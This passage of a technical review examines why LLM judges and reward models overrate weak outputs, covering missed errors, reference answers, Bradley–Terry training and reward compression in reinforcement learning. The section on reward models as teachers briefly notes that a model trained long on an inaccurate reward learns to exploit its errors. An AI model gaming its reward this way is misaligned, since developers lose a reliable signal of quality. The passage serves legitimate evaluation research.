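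The size of the earlier score mattered little. Telling the judge about the earlier attempt shifted its token probabilities markedly, but changing the number from one failing score to another made little further difference, most clearly for GPT-4.1. The information seems to make the judge more severe rather than pull its score toward a specific number. All 20 texts were of moderate to good quality, so the experiment does not show whether a terrible text would also lose points, or whether an overly generous earlier score would raise its score.

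### Whether training teaches judges to avoid extreme scores

Developers train chat models partly on human preferences, and people may prefer tactful, measured answers. One hypothesis is that this training makes a model less likely to call anything terrible or perfect, even when it is used as a judge.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* suggests that the compression in its clock-drawing scores is intrinsic to the models, because neither of its prompt changes removed it. Even if that is right, it would not show that preference training is the cause, since rational shrinkage toward the average could be just as hard to remove with a prompt.

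A general aversion to extremes also can't be the whole explanation, because chat models differ too much in how they score. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the answers in the tests by Li, Dou and colleagues. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), models predicted how people would rate videos. Qwen's ratings clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82 against 1.43 for the human ratings. Gemini mainly rated too low, averaging 2.66 against the human 3.51. Scored examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the clustering without eliminating it, and the reasoning made the downward shift worse in both models.

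A narrower version of the hypothesis is that training discourages only low scores, because people dislike harsh criticism. This would directly compress scores at the low end, and it fits the generous ratings for rejected answers and GPT-5 giving too few zeros to the worst clock drawings. It does not fit the judges that marked essays and data-science projects far more harshly than people did, or the gap between stated scores and probes on fluency, where the stated scores were too low.

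The obvious test is to have the same model grade the same outputs before and after preference training, but none of these studies did this. The test is feasible because the developers of some open models, such as OLMo, publish versions from both stages. If the hypothesis is right, the later version should give the worst outputs a 1 less often, but a probe of its internal state should identify them as accurately as in the earlier version. If the probe is also less accurate, the training has affected the model's internal assessment of the outputs as well as the scores it gives them.

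## When the evaluator does not see what is wrong

A judge can convert its assessment into a score accurately and still overrate weak work because it has missed the errors. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost, although one gave it as $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the error. Reading its score probabilities differently is very unlikely to have helped in the first three runs, because the error cannot be detected from the reply alone.

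### Why missed errors affect weak work most

Suppose a marking scheme starts at 10 points and takes off 2 for each error. An evaluator detects each error with probability d, independently of the others, and never reports an error that isn't there. An answer with n errors deserves 10 − 2n points and gets, on average,

10 − 2dn

| Errors | Deserved score | Average score if d = 0.5 | Average score if d = 0 |
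|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A correct answer has no errors to miss, so it gets the right score whatever d is. The overrating grows with each error and reaches 5 points for the worst answer when d is 0.5. An evaluator that detects nothing gives an answer with five errors the same score as an answer with one. The fitted lines in the physics study had a similar shape.

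If d is constant, though, the slope equals d along the whole scale, so a constant d alone does not compress the low end. The evaluator still gets worse at telling answers apart toward the bottom, because the number of errors it detects varies more when there are more errors to detect. With d = 0.5, it never scores an answer with one error above a correct one, although it ties them half the time. It scores an answer with five errors above an answer with four about 25% of the time.

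The slope of score against quality is flatter at the low end if the evaluator detects a smaller share of the errors in weak work. This is plausible because hard questions get weaker answers and are also harder to mark. Suppose each error should take two points off a score of 10, and the evaluator detects 80% of errors on an easy question but 30% on a hard one. An easy answer with one error then gets 8.4 on average, and a hard answer with five errors gets 7.0. Their correct scores are 8 and 0, so a gap of 8 points shrinks to 1.4. The early physics markers were most generous on electromagnetism, where the solutions were weakest.

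All this applies to answers that look complete. A nearly empty answer has no hidden errors, and in the biology study most models had little trouble grading answers that contained nothing correct.

### Judging with and without a reference answer

If a judge overlooks errors because it doesn't know the right answer, supplying the answer should help. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 questions written by financial professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered every question, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as right or wrong. An answer with any wrong part counted as wrong.

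Five of the models also judged the answers one at a time. The researchers split the results by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly. The table shows agreement with the human markers, from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect):

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
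| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves. Adding a reference greatly improved the same judges' results on the same questions and answers. These judges date from 2024, and the groups of questions were small enough that GPT-4o's result of 0.16 has a margin of error of 0.14, but the gain from adding a reference is far larger than that margin.

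A reference helps the judges mainly when it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall agreement with the human markers was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question and 0.69 with the correct one. It fell to 0.21 with a reference that the researchers had edited to be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also found errors in the existing benchmark, where 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

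*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports the same leniency in three languages. Judges without a reference answer gave wrong answers too much credit, and adding one reversed up to 85% of the right-or-wrong verdicts in some settings. On a sample with human labels, the changes generally moved toward the human verdicts.

A much newer judge also depends on the reference answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was. A program computed the reference answers from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Claude Opus 5.5 and two small Qwen3 models judged each answer given the reference answer,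 the passages the system had retrieved, or neither.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the calibration slope is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted:

| Judge | Information | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 97.7% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| Opus 5.5 | Passages | 66.8% | 8.9% | 0.58 |
| Opus 5.5 | Neither | 69.3% | 11.1% | 0.58 |
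| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 83.4% | 10.3% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Passages | 59.1% | 30.1% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 58.9% | 45.7% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 92.7% | 17.0% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Passages | 55.5% | 25.6% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 77.6% | 58.0% | 0.20 |

The passages did not help Opus, because eight excerpts cannot confirm a statistic that summarizes hundreds of papers. Opus is a strong model, so its problem here was mostly missing information. Part of the gain from the key may come from an accompanying rule that told the judge how close a number had to be.

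The most convincing wrong answers came from the best of the six systems, which queried the database of device records directly and was right 52.6% of the time. Without the answer key, Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. When Opus could see the queries and their results, it found some of the mistakes, such as a mean computed in place of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

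References work less well when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues had judges check news summaries and found that adding a correct reference summary alone was no better than showing them only the output. When judges also had the original article, adding the reference removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. A judge may treat any difference from the reference as an error. On a collection of claims with known labels, giving judges the source raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed) from 57–59% to 78–80%, where 50% is chance. The three judges differed in price by a factor of 10 or more, yet the worst one with the source did better than the best one without it.

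A judge may also disregard the reference answer it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned in training.

### What a judge does when it cannot check

Missing information can also lower the scores of good work. Without the key, Opus rejected 31% of the correct answers and accepted 11% of the wrong ones, while Qwen3-8B rejected 22% of the correct answers and accepted 58% of the wrong ones. Neither judge could check the answers properly, but Opus tended to reject answers it could not confirm and Qwen tended to accept them. Only Qwen's tendency inflates the scores of weak work, which is the effect to be explained.

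Accepting wrong answers can invert a ranking. One of the six systems had no access to the research literature and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers, and both Qwen judges ranked it first. In contrast, Opus's verdicts implied an overall accuracy of 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%, because the correct answers it rejected offset most of the wrong ones it accepted.

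AI judges often seem to accept feedback on code by default. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judge one another's feedback. On the feedback that experts had labeled, most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, so they accepted valid comments only about 20 percentage points more often than invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, at 53.5%, but accepted the fewest valid ones, at 83.8%.

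Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would not have noticed that it missed every invalid comment. The judges may also have leaned toward accepting comments because most feedback from these models was valid, which would be reasonable. That would be a nearly extreme case of the shrinkage toward the average described earlier, because the judges could barely tell valid comments from invalid ones.

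### Fluency and length in place of quality

A judge that cannot check an answer can still see how fluent, long and well formatted it is. If the judge relies on these features, it will give weak work that reads well the same score as better work that reads equally well.

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models grade 5,269 student essays from three collections. The models generally scored weak essays higher than human raters did and strong essays lower, and the difference changed roughly linearly from weak to strong essays. The researchers then read the essays with the largest disagreements. The overrated essays were mostly short and thinly argued but readable, and the models often wrote that these essays addressed the question. The underrated ones were long and well developed, with small spelling or grammar mistakes that the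 human raters had evidently let pass.

In one of the collections, the researchers also compared the length and readability of essays at each score given by human raters. Higher-scoring essays were much longer but about as readable as lower-scoring ones. A model that gave a lot of weight to readability would therefore have little basis for distinguishing weak essays from strong ones.

The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from reading selected cases. Mathew and colleagues state that existing datasets cannot test whether human raters forgive small errors in well-developed essays. The explanation does fit Rangel and Davalos's finding that length affected human scores more than the models' scores. But only the overrated essays suggest that the models failed to detect something. In the strong essays, the models detected real mistakes and gave them more weight than the human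 raters did.

The models' written feedback also suggests that they may miss faults in weak essays. It contained more criticism when they gave low scores and more praise when they gave high ones. A model that recognized a weak essay's faults but avoided low numbers would pair harsh comments with a generous score. The models generally do not seem to have done this. This evidence is indirect, because the models wrote the comments and scores together and may have just kept them consistent.

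Invented content can also look good to a judge that has nothing to check it against. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote translations, summaries and peer reviews for ten collections of texts, following about 30 instructions for each. Some asked for faithful work in various styles, and others for manipulated or careless work. The same model then compared the outputs in pairs.

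With the source text, the judge scored faithful outputs more than half a standard deviation above manipulated and careless ones in nine of the ten collections. Without it, the judge did so in four. In three others it scored the manipulated and careless outputs higher, with the largest gap, 1.69 standard deviations, in peer reviews. Without the original article, the judge could not check which dramatic details in a news summary were true, and it scored one fabricated summary that turned a story into a conspiracy theory above the summary a person had written. It still scored faithful summaries higher in that collection as a whole.

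### Solving and grading

Results from Krumdick and colleagues suggest that judges grade badly when they cannot solve the problem themselves. Mathematics is well suited to testing this because its answers are clearly right or wrong.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed eight open-weight judges two solutions to the same problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90% of the time on grade-school problems and 61% on competition problems. The four main judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct and did worst when both were wrong. We would expect this pattern if judges miss errors and accept what they cannot fault. But problems that two models both solve are also easier, so the comparison does not separate the effect of errors from the effect of difficulty.

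The same judges favored solutions from stronger models even when those solutions were wrong. When only the weaker model had the right answer, the judges often judged this correctly less than 20% of the time. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple features of the wording, without checking the mathematics. Strong models may write in a way that is persuasive to judges. But correct solutions may also differ in style from wrong ones, so some of the predicted verdicts could have been sound.

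Qwen 2.5 72B solved the most problems, but the much smaller Qwen 2.5 14B judged more accurately on all three sets of problems. Jain and colleagues found a similar gap between doing a task and judging it in code feedback, where models whose own comments were valid more than 90% of the time still missed most invalid comments. Those invalid comments came from capable models, so they were probably mistakes that such models have trouble detecting.

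For university mathematics, the main evidence is *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), in which seven judge models graded more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of 272 problems. Experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. They passed 67.7%, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. In the more abstract fields, Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. *QEDBENCH* also reports that Maverick passed 74.8% of flawed proofs. If these figures cover the same proofs, Maverick passed about 98% of the sound ones. The difference between those two pass rates gives a slope of only about 0.23.

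Formatting seems to explain some of this leniency. Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), a researcher's post about the benchmark, adds that changing the prompt did not fix the problem.

QEDBENCH shows that judges miss errors in proofs but only hints at why. Models' ability to write proofs varied greatly by field. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, passed every problem on ordinary differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. If models grade leniently because they cannot solve the problem themselves, they should accept more flawed proofs in the fields where their own proofs fail. The benchmark's headline results treat solving and grading separately, so they do not show whether this happens.

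Krumdick and colleagues tested the link more directly. They also showed that a judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a reference, because an answer that repeats the judge's mistake will match it. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement with the human markers was 0.13 when it used its own answers as the reference, compared with 0.16 when it had no reference.

### Telling missed errors from lost differences

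If the judge sees the difference between a poor answer and a terrible one but gives them the same number, the difference should still be recoverable without new information. If the judge never noticed the errors, something has to supply what it lacks. Three tests give different results in the two cases:

| Test on weak outputs | If the score loses the difference | If the judge misses the errors |
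|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of two outputs | Usually picks the better one | Close to chance |
| Probe of the judge's internal state | Separates them | Does not separate them |
| Correct reference or source text | Little improvement | Large improvement |

By these tests, both causes occur. GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two answers that it had scored equally, and probes recovered information about coherence that was missing from the judges' scores. However, comparison alone did not make up for missing knowledge. On the finance and reasoning questions that GPT-4o could not answer, its agreement was only 0.30 when it compared a right answer with a wrong one, and adding a reference raised this to 0.83.

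The tests can mislead because a comparison sometimes adds information. Two answers that disagree show the judge where to look, so it may pick the better one even if it missed the error when scoring them separately. Robertson and Koyejo used this effect deliberately by asking GPT-4o-mini whether two outputs came from the same source instead of which was better. Without the source text, its answers distinguished faithful work from manipulated or careless work in all ten collections. A reference can also do more than reveal errors, because it shows the judge what standard to apply.

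Most of these experiments labeled answers only as right or wrong, so they show that judges overrate bad answers but not whether judges can tell bad answers from worse ones. Researchers could measure that by planting between one and five errors in otherwise correct answers and having a judge score each version twice, the second time with a list of the errors. If the scores spread out once the judge has the list, the judge had been missing the errors. If the version with five errors still scores almost as high as the version with one, the problem is how the judge converts known errors into a score.

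## Reward models and the ranking of poor answers

A reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons, not from a written scale like the one in an LLM judge's prompt. The gap between its scores for a poor answer and a terrible one therefore depends on which answers people compared and how consistently they chose between them.

### What Bradley–Terry training determines

Bradley–Terry training assumes that every answer has a reward r, and that people prefer answer w to answer l with probability

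σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, not a standard deviation. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most likely. Maximizing a probability is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm, so when people chose w and rejected l, the loss is

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

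The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), which gives the gradient:

∂L/∂r_w = −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l))

∂L/∂r_l = 1 − σ(r_w − r_l)

Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's reward down with equal strength. That strength is the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected answer being better. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and only 0.02 when the chosen answer is already 4 points ahead, so further training on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin changes the model little.

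The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a comparison of two terrible answers counts as much as a comparison of two excellent ones with the same difference in reward. The formula therefore does not compress the low end. If reward models do compress it, the cause must be the comparisons or how the model generalizes from them.

Disagreement among the people who choose is one possible cause. If they prefer w in a share p of comparisons, the expected loss is lowest when

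r_w − r_l = log(p / (1 − p))

A 90% preference gives a gap of 2.2, and a 60% preference gives 0.4. The gap measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If people are less consistent about poor answers, as the markers of the computer-vision exam were, a perfectly fitted reward model will score those answers closer together.

The estimated gap is uncertain when there are few comparisons. If people compare the same two answers n times, its standard error is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). With ten comparisons split almost evenly, the standard error is 0.63, larger than the gap for a 60% preference.

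Comparing two poor answers through a good one is much less efficient than comparing them directly. Suppose a good answer beats a poor one 99% of the time and a terrible one 99.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the poor answer should beat the terrible one 67% of the time. Measuring that gap through the good answer takes about 130 times as many comparisons as measuring it directly, because it requires distinguishing a 1% loss rate for the good answer from a 0.5% loss rate.

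Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that people usually compare each answer only once. That gives N/2 comparisons for N answers, but estimating a separate score for each answer takes at least on the order of N log N. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with the Bradley-Terry formula, had more than 26,000 comparisons per model on average.

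A reward model predicts the reward from features of the text, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Its scores for poor answers then depend on patterns learned from other answers. A model trained mostly on pairs of one good and one poor answer could learn to recognize a poor answer without learning what makes one poor answer worse than another.

### The effect of which answers people compare

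More data does not always solve the problem. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when no set of rewards reproduces people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards can depend on the mix of answers in the training data, even if the data are unlimited and the preferences stay the same. These rewards match how often each answer wins on average against the sampled answers, but they can be wrong about particular pairs.

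Careless labeling is enough to meet the condition. Suppose people click the wrong answer 10% of the time even when the choice is obvious, so they choose a good answer over either a poor or a terrible one 90% of the time. Suppose they also choose the poor answer over the terrible one 80% of the time, because that choice is less obvious. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit all three figures. If good beats poor 90% of the time and poor beats terrible 80% of the time, the formula implies that good beats terrible 97% of the time, not 90%.

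The fitted rewards are a compromise that favors the most common pairs. The table shows the result when the rest of the data consists of poor and terrible answers in equal numbers:

| Share of good answers in the data | Reward gap between poor and terrible | Implied preference for the poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 20% | 1.23 | 77% |
| None | 1.39 | 80% |

When most answers in the data are good, the gap between the poor answer and the terrible one shrinks to little more than a third of its proper size. The same mechanism would compress the top of the range if most answers were terrible. But developers usually sample answers from a model that already follows instructions fairly well, so the low end is probably more likely to be compressed.

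### Accuracy on two poor answers

RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, counts how often a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. A reward model that gave 1 to every good answer and 0 to every bad one would get a perfect result when the chosen answer is good and the rejected one is bad, but it would do no better than chance at ranking two bad answers.

No benchmark appears to report reward models' accuracy separately for pairs of poor answers and pairs of good ones, though several tests come close. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025), a study of reward models for speech quality, sorted pairs of recordings by the difference between their human ratings. Even the best model put at least 40% of the closest pairs in the wrong order. But the study did not separate close pairs of excellent recordings from close pairs of terrible ones.

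*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on 500 role-playing prompts, each with 5 to 10 answers labeled good, normal or bad. The answer that a standard Bradley–Terry model scored lowest was bad 83.6% of the time, compared with 68.7% for an answer picked at random. Any bad answer counted as a success, so the test does not show whether the lowest-scored answer was the worst one.

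Good average results can also hide failures on a particular kind of pair. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models on the pairs they disagreed on most, using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which answer was better. The best reward model agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs and the worst on 24.9%, although the worst had ranked much higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The researchers chose pairs by disagreement rather than by answer quality, so these failures may or may not have involved poor answers.

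The closest measurement for poor answers comes from LLM judges. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, collected wrong answers to four kinds of task for which they could measure how wrong each answer was. In one task, for example, a model had to find the shortest path through a network, so a path of length 8 was less wrong than one of length 11 when the right answer was 5. These are GPT-4o's results at picking the less wrong of two wrong answers:

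| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 56.2% |
| Direct comparison, keeping only verdicts that survived swapping the order | 62.4% |
| Separate scores, keeping the half of pairs with the largest score gaps | 64.1% |
| Separate scores, keeping the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps | 70.9% |

Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 performed at chance level in direct comparison. Only the first row covers every pair, since the other methods discard the pairs the judge was least sure about. Yao and colleagues also found that judges often gave the same score to answers that were not equally wrong. The measures of wrongness were imperfect, and the judges date from 2024. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at ranking wrong answers to it, so newer judges are probably better at this ranking.

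### Whether poor pairs are worth training on

One study seems to provide evidence against collecting more comparisons between poor answers, the obvious remedy if such comparisons are scarce. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 0 to 9, then built training sets from pairs of answers. They grouped the pairs by the score of the better answer, with 8 or more as high and 6 or less as low, and kept the same mix of score gaps in each group. The model trained on high-scoring pairs beat the one trained on low-scoring pairs by 9.35 points overall, on benchmarks scored out of 100, and by 17.1 points on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

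That comparison is between two extremes. When He and colleagues added high-scoring pairs to a procedure that already used better scoring and moderate score gaps, the average rose by only 1.36 points.

They suggest that low-scoring pairs amplify noise, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that neither answer in a low-scoring pair is worth imitating. The study did not train reward models. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself, with an answer's reward defined as

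r = β log(π / π_ref)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the answer, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. Training on a pair makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answer is mediocre, the model can learn to write mediocre answers even if the label is accurate.

More accurate labels made surprisingly little difference when Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs of wrong answers, which suggests that noise may not be the main problem with poor pairs. They used one set of labels from GPT-4o's filtered comparisons and another taken directly from their measures of wrongness. GPT-4o's labels matched those measures about 62% of the time. When the wrong answers were Llama's own, its accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points across the four tasks with either set of labels. When the wrong answers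 came from three models, it rose by 3.7 points with GPT-4o's labels and 4.9 with the accurate ones.

Results on score gaps are further evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. Labels should be most reliable when the gap is widest, yet He and colleagues got worse results from gaps of 4 points or more than from gaps of 2 or 3.

Pairs that contain a right answer give the imitation explanation some support. On the three tasks where Yao and colleagues tried both, pairs of a right and a wrong answer raised accuracy by up to 13 points, and pairs of two wrong answers by about 6. But the right-and-wrong pairs also have a clearer contrast, so this result does not isolate the benefit of having a good answer to imitate. Answers with low scores can also be useful training material. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026), all three reward models tested gave some of their lower scores to the solutions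 that improved small models' mathematics most in training.

If Llama 3.1 70B compressed the low end of the scale when it scored answers for the AIR study, a 2-point gap between low-scoring answers would represent a larger difference in quality than a 2-point gap between high-scoring ones. The study's groups would then not have been properly matched for difference in quality, and the low-scoring pairs might have trained poorly for the same reason as the wide-gap pairs.

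A reward model ranks answers and never imitates them. If poor pairs cause trouble in training because models imitate the answers, the pairs are harmless to a reward model and may be the only way for it to learn to tell poor answers apart. If the trouble is noise, the pairs could harm a reward model too. The evidence leans toward imitation, so a developer who dropped low-scoring pairs from a reward model's training data because of the AIR result might cause the model to compress quality differences among poor answers. Training two reward models, one with such pairs and one without, and testing both on poor answers would show whether the pairs help or harm.

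### What compression does to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In the simplest case, the model chooses among a fixed set of answers and has one adjustable number θ for each. If it gives answer y with probability π(y), the gradient of its expected reward is

∂E[r] / ∂θ(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

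If every likely answer gets the same reward, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. If compression cuts all the differences to a fifth, it also cuts the gradient to a fifth, even though the ranking is still perfect.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a version of this for ordinary language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards across the answers the model is likely to give, averaged over prompts. Cutting the reward differences to a fifth of their size divides V by 25, which makes the minimum time about 2.9 times as long. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients.

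The researchers also tested the effect in practice by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They used a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They then shrank the differences between its scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. For comparison, they trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked Pythia's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time but had about three to six times the variance.

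Pythia's true reward rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. Across all the reward functions, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. These correlations may not generalize, because there were only a handful of reward functions and one was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because a model that trains long enough on an inaccurate reward learns to exploit the reward's errors.

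Multiplying every reward by the same constant can compensate for uniform compression, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling does not fix low-end compression. If the rewards for good answers are well spread out, the overall scale looks normal, but a weak model whose answers are all poor still gets nearly equal rewards. A strong model can therefore learn quickly from the same reward model that a weak one learns from slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can differ from one language model to another for this reason, and their experimental results with several Pythia and Llama models are consistent with this.

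### Standardizing rewards within a group

Some training methods, including the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), rescale the rewards for each prompt. They subtract the average reward for the group of answers from each answer's reward, then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward is exactly a + b × quality, a and b cancel out, so it doesn't matter how small b is.

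The division also magnifies any part of the reward that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and compression cuts the standard deviation of the signal from 1 to 0.2:

| Signal | Noise | Noise as a share of the variance | Two answers in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 / 1.04 = 4% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 / 0.08 = 50% | 75% |

The last column assumes that quality and noise both follow normal distributions. Standardization does not change the order of the answers, so the ranking is equally unreliable with or without it, but it does change the size of the model's steps. The compressed rewards have only about 28% of the original spread, so without standardization the model takes smaller steps when the rewards carry less information. Standardization restores the steps to full size, even though half of the variance in the rewards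 is noise.

Averaging over many prompts cancels a reward model's errors only if they are random. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are more likely to be consistent biases, such as slightly higher scores for longer answers. Such a bias has little effect when answers differ widely in quality. In a group of poor answers with nearly equal rewards, length could determine which ones score above average, and the model being trained would learn to write longer poor answers.

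An LLM judge that gives whole-number scores can cause the opposite problem. If it gives all the answers in a group the same score, there are no differences to magnify, and the model learns nothing from that group.

### Using the size of a preference

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. If people also record how much better the chosen answer is, the loss can use that information. One common version subtracts a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

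L = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

The strength of the push becomes 1 − σ(r_w − r_l − m), so it falls to 0.5 only when the chosen answer is m points ahead, rather than when the two rewards are equal. Training therefore pushes answers further apart when the recorded preference is strong. Another version multiplies the ordinary loss by m, so strong preferences count for more. This does not change the best gap for a pair considered alone, but it does affect which pairs the model fits when it cannot fit them all.

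A margin term in the loss can separate a poor answer from a terrible one only if annotators record a large difference between them. If they mark the difference as slight because both answers are bad, the reward model will learn the same compression. The same problem arises when the margins come from an LLM judge that gives bad answers similar scores.

The measured gains from adding a margin are small. In the role-playing test, it raised overall pair accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, and the share of lowest-scored answers that were bad from 83.6% to 84.2%. With general training data added, the gains were slightly larger. Pair accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.3%, and the share of lowest-scored answers that were bad rose from 86.0% to 87.2%.

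*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a different loss that also uses labels for absolute quality. Its reward model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that the chosen answer's score is higher than the rejected one's. The labels steer bad answers toward 1–3, normal ones toward 4–6 and good ones toward 7–9. With the mixed training data, the lowest-scored answer was bad 89.9% of the time.

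This gives the scores a fixed meaning, which ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards lack. But it may not spread out scores at the low end, because all bad answers must fit within a two-point range. The model can still learn to rank bad answers, since the training data can include pairs in which both answers are bad, but the test did not measure whether it does.

### When the order of poor answers matters

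Low-end compression does little harm when a developer generates many answers and keeps only the one with the highest reward. If several of the answers are good, the order of the poor ones is irrelevant, because a poor answer causes trouble only if it outscores every good one. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal for this use, however close together its scores are. Reinforcement learning on easy tasks is similar once most of the model's answers are good, because the useful differences are then at the top of the range.

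Early in training and on hard tasks, a model may produce no good answers. Before its extra training, Llama 3 8B solved 14% of the shortest-path problems that Yao and colleagues gave it, and only 3% of the biographies it wrote counted as correct. If those rates applied equally to every question, all the answers in a group of eight would be wrong 29% of the time for paths and 80% of the time for biographies. A reward that only marks answers as right or wrong gives every answer in such a group a 0, the most extreme form of low-end compression, so any progress on those questions has to come from ranking the wrong answers.

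Training Llama only on the pairs of wrong answers that GPT-4o scored furthest apart raised its accuracy to as much as 30% on shortest paths and 13% on biographies. The shortest-paths result was better than the 27% Llama reached when trained on pairs of a right and a wrong answer, although those pairs had been more useful on average.

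## Using scores to catch bad outputs and behavior

Developers also use evaluator scores after training to decide which outputs a person should check. A chatbot or agent can produce thousands of outputs a day, most of them fine. The simplest method is to send every output that scores below a cutoff to a human reviewer.

### From a score to an alarm

A higher cutoff improves recall, the share of bad outputs that are flagged, but it also causes more false alarms, which are acceptable outputs that are flagged. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are bad, depends heavily on the base rate (the share of all outputs that are bad).

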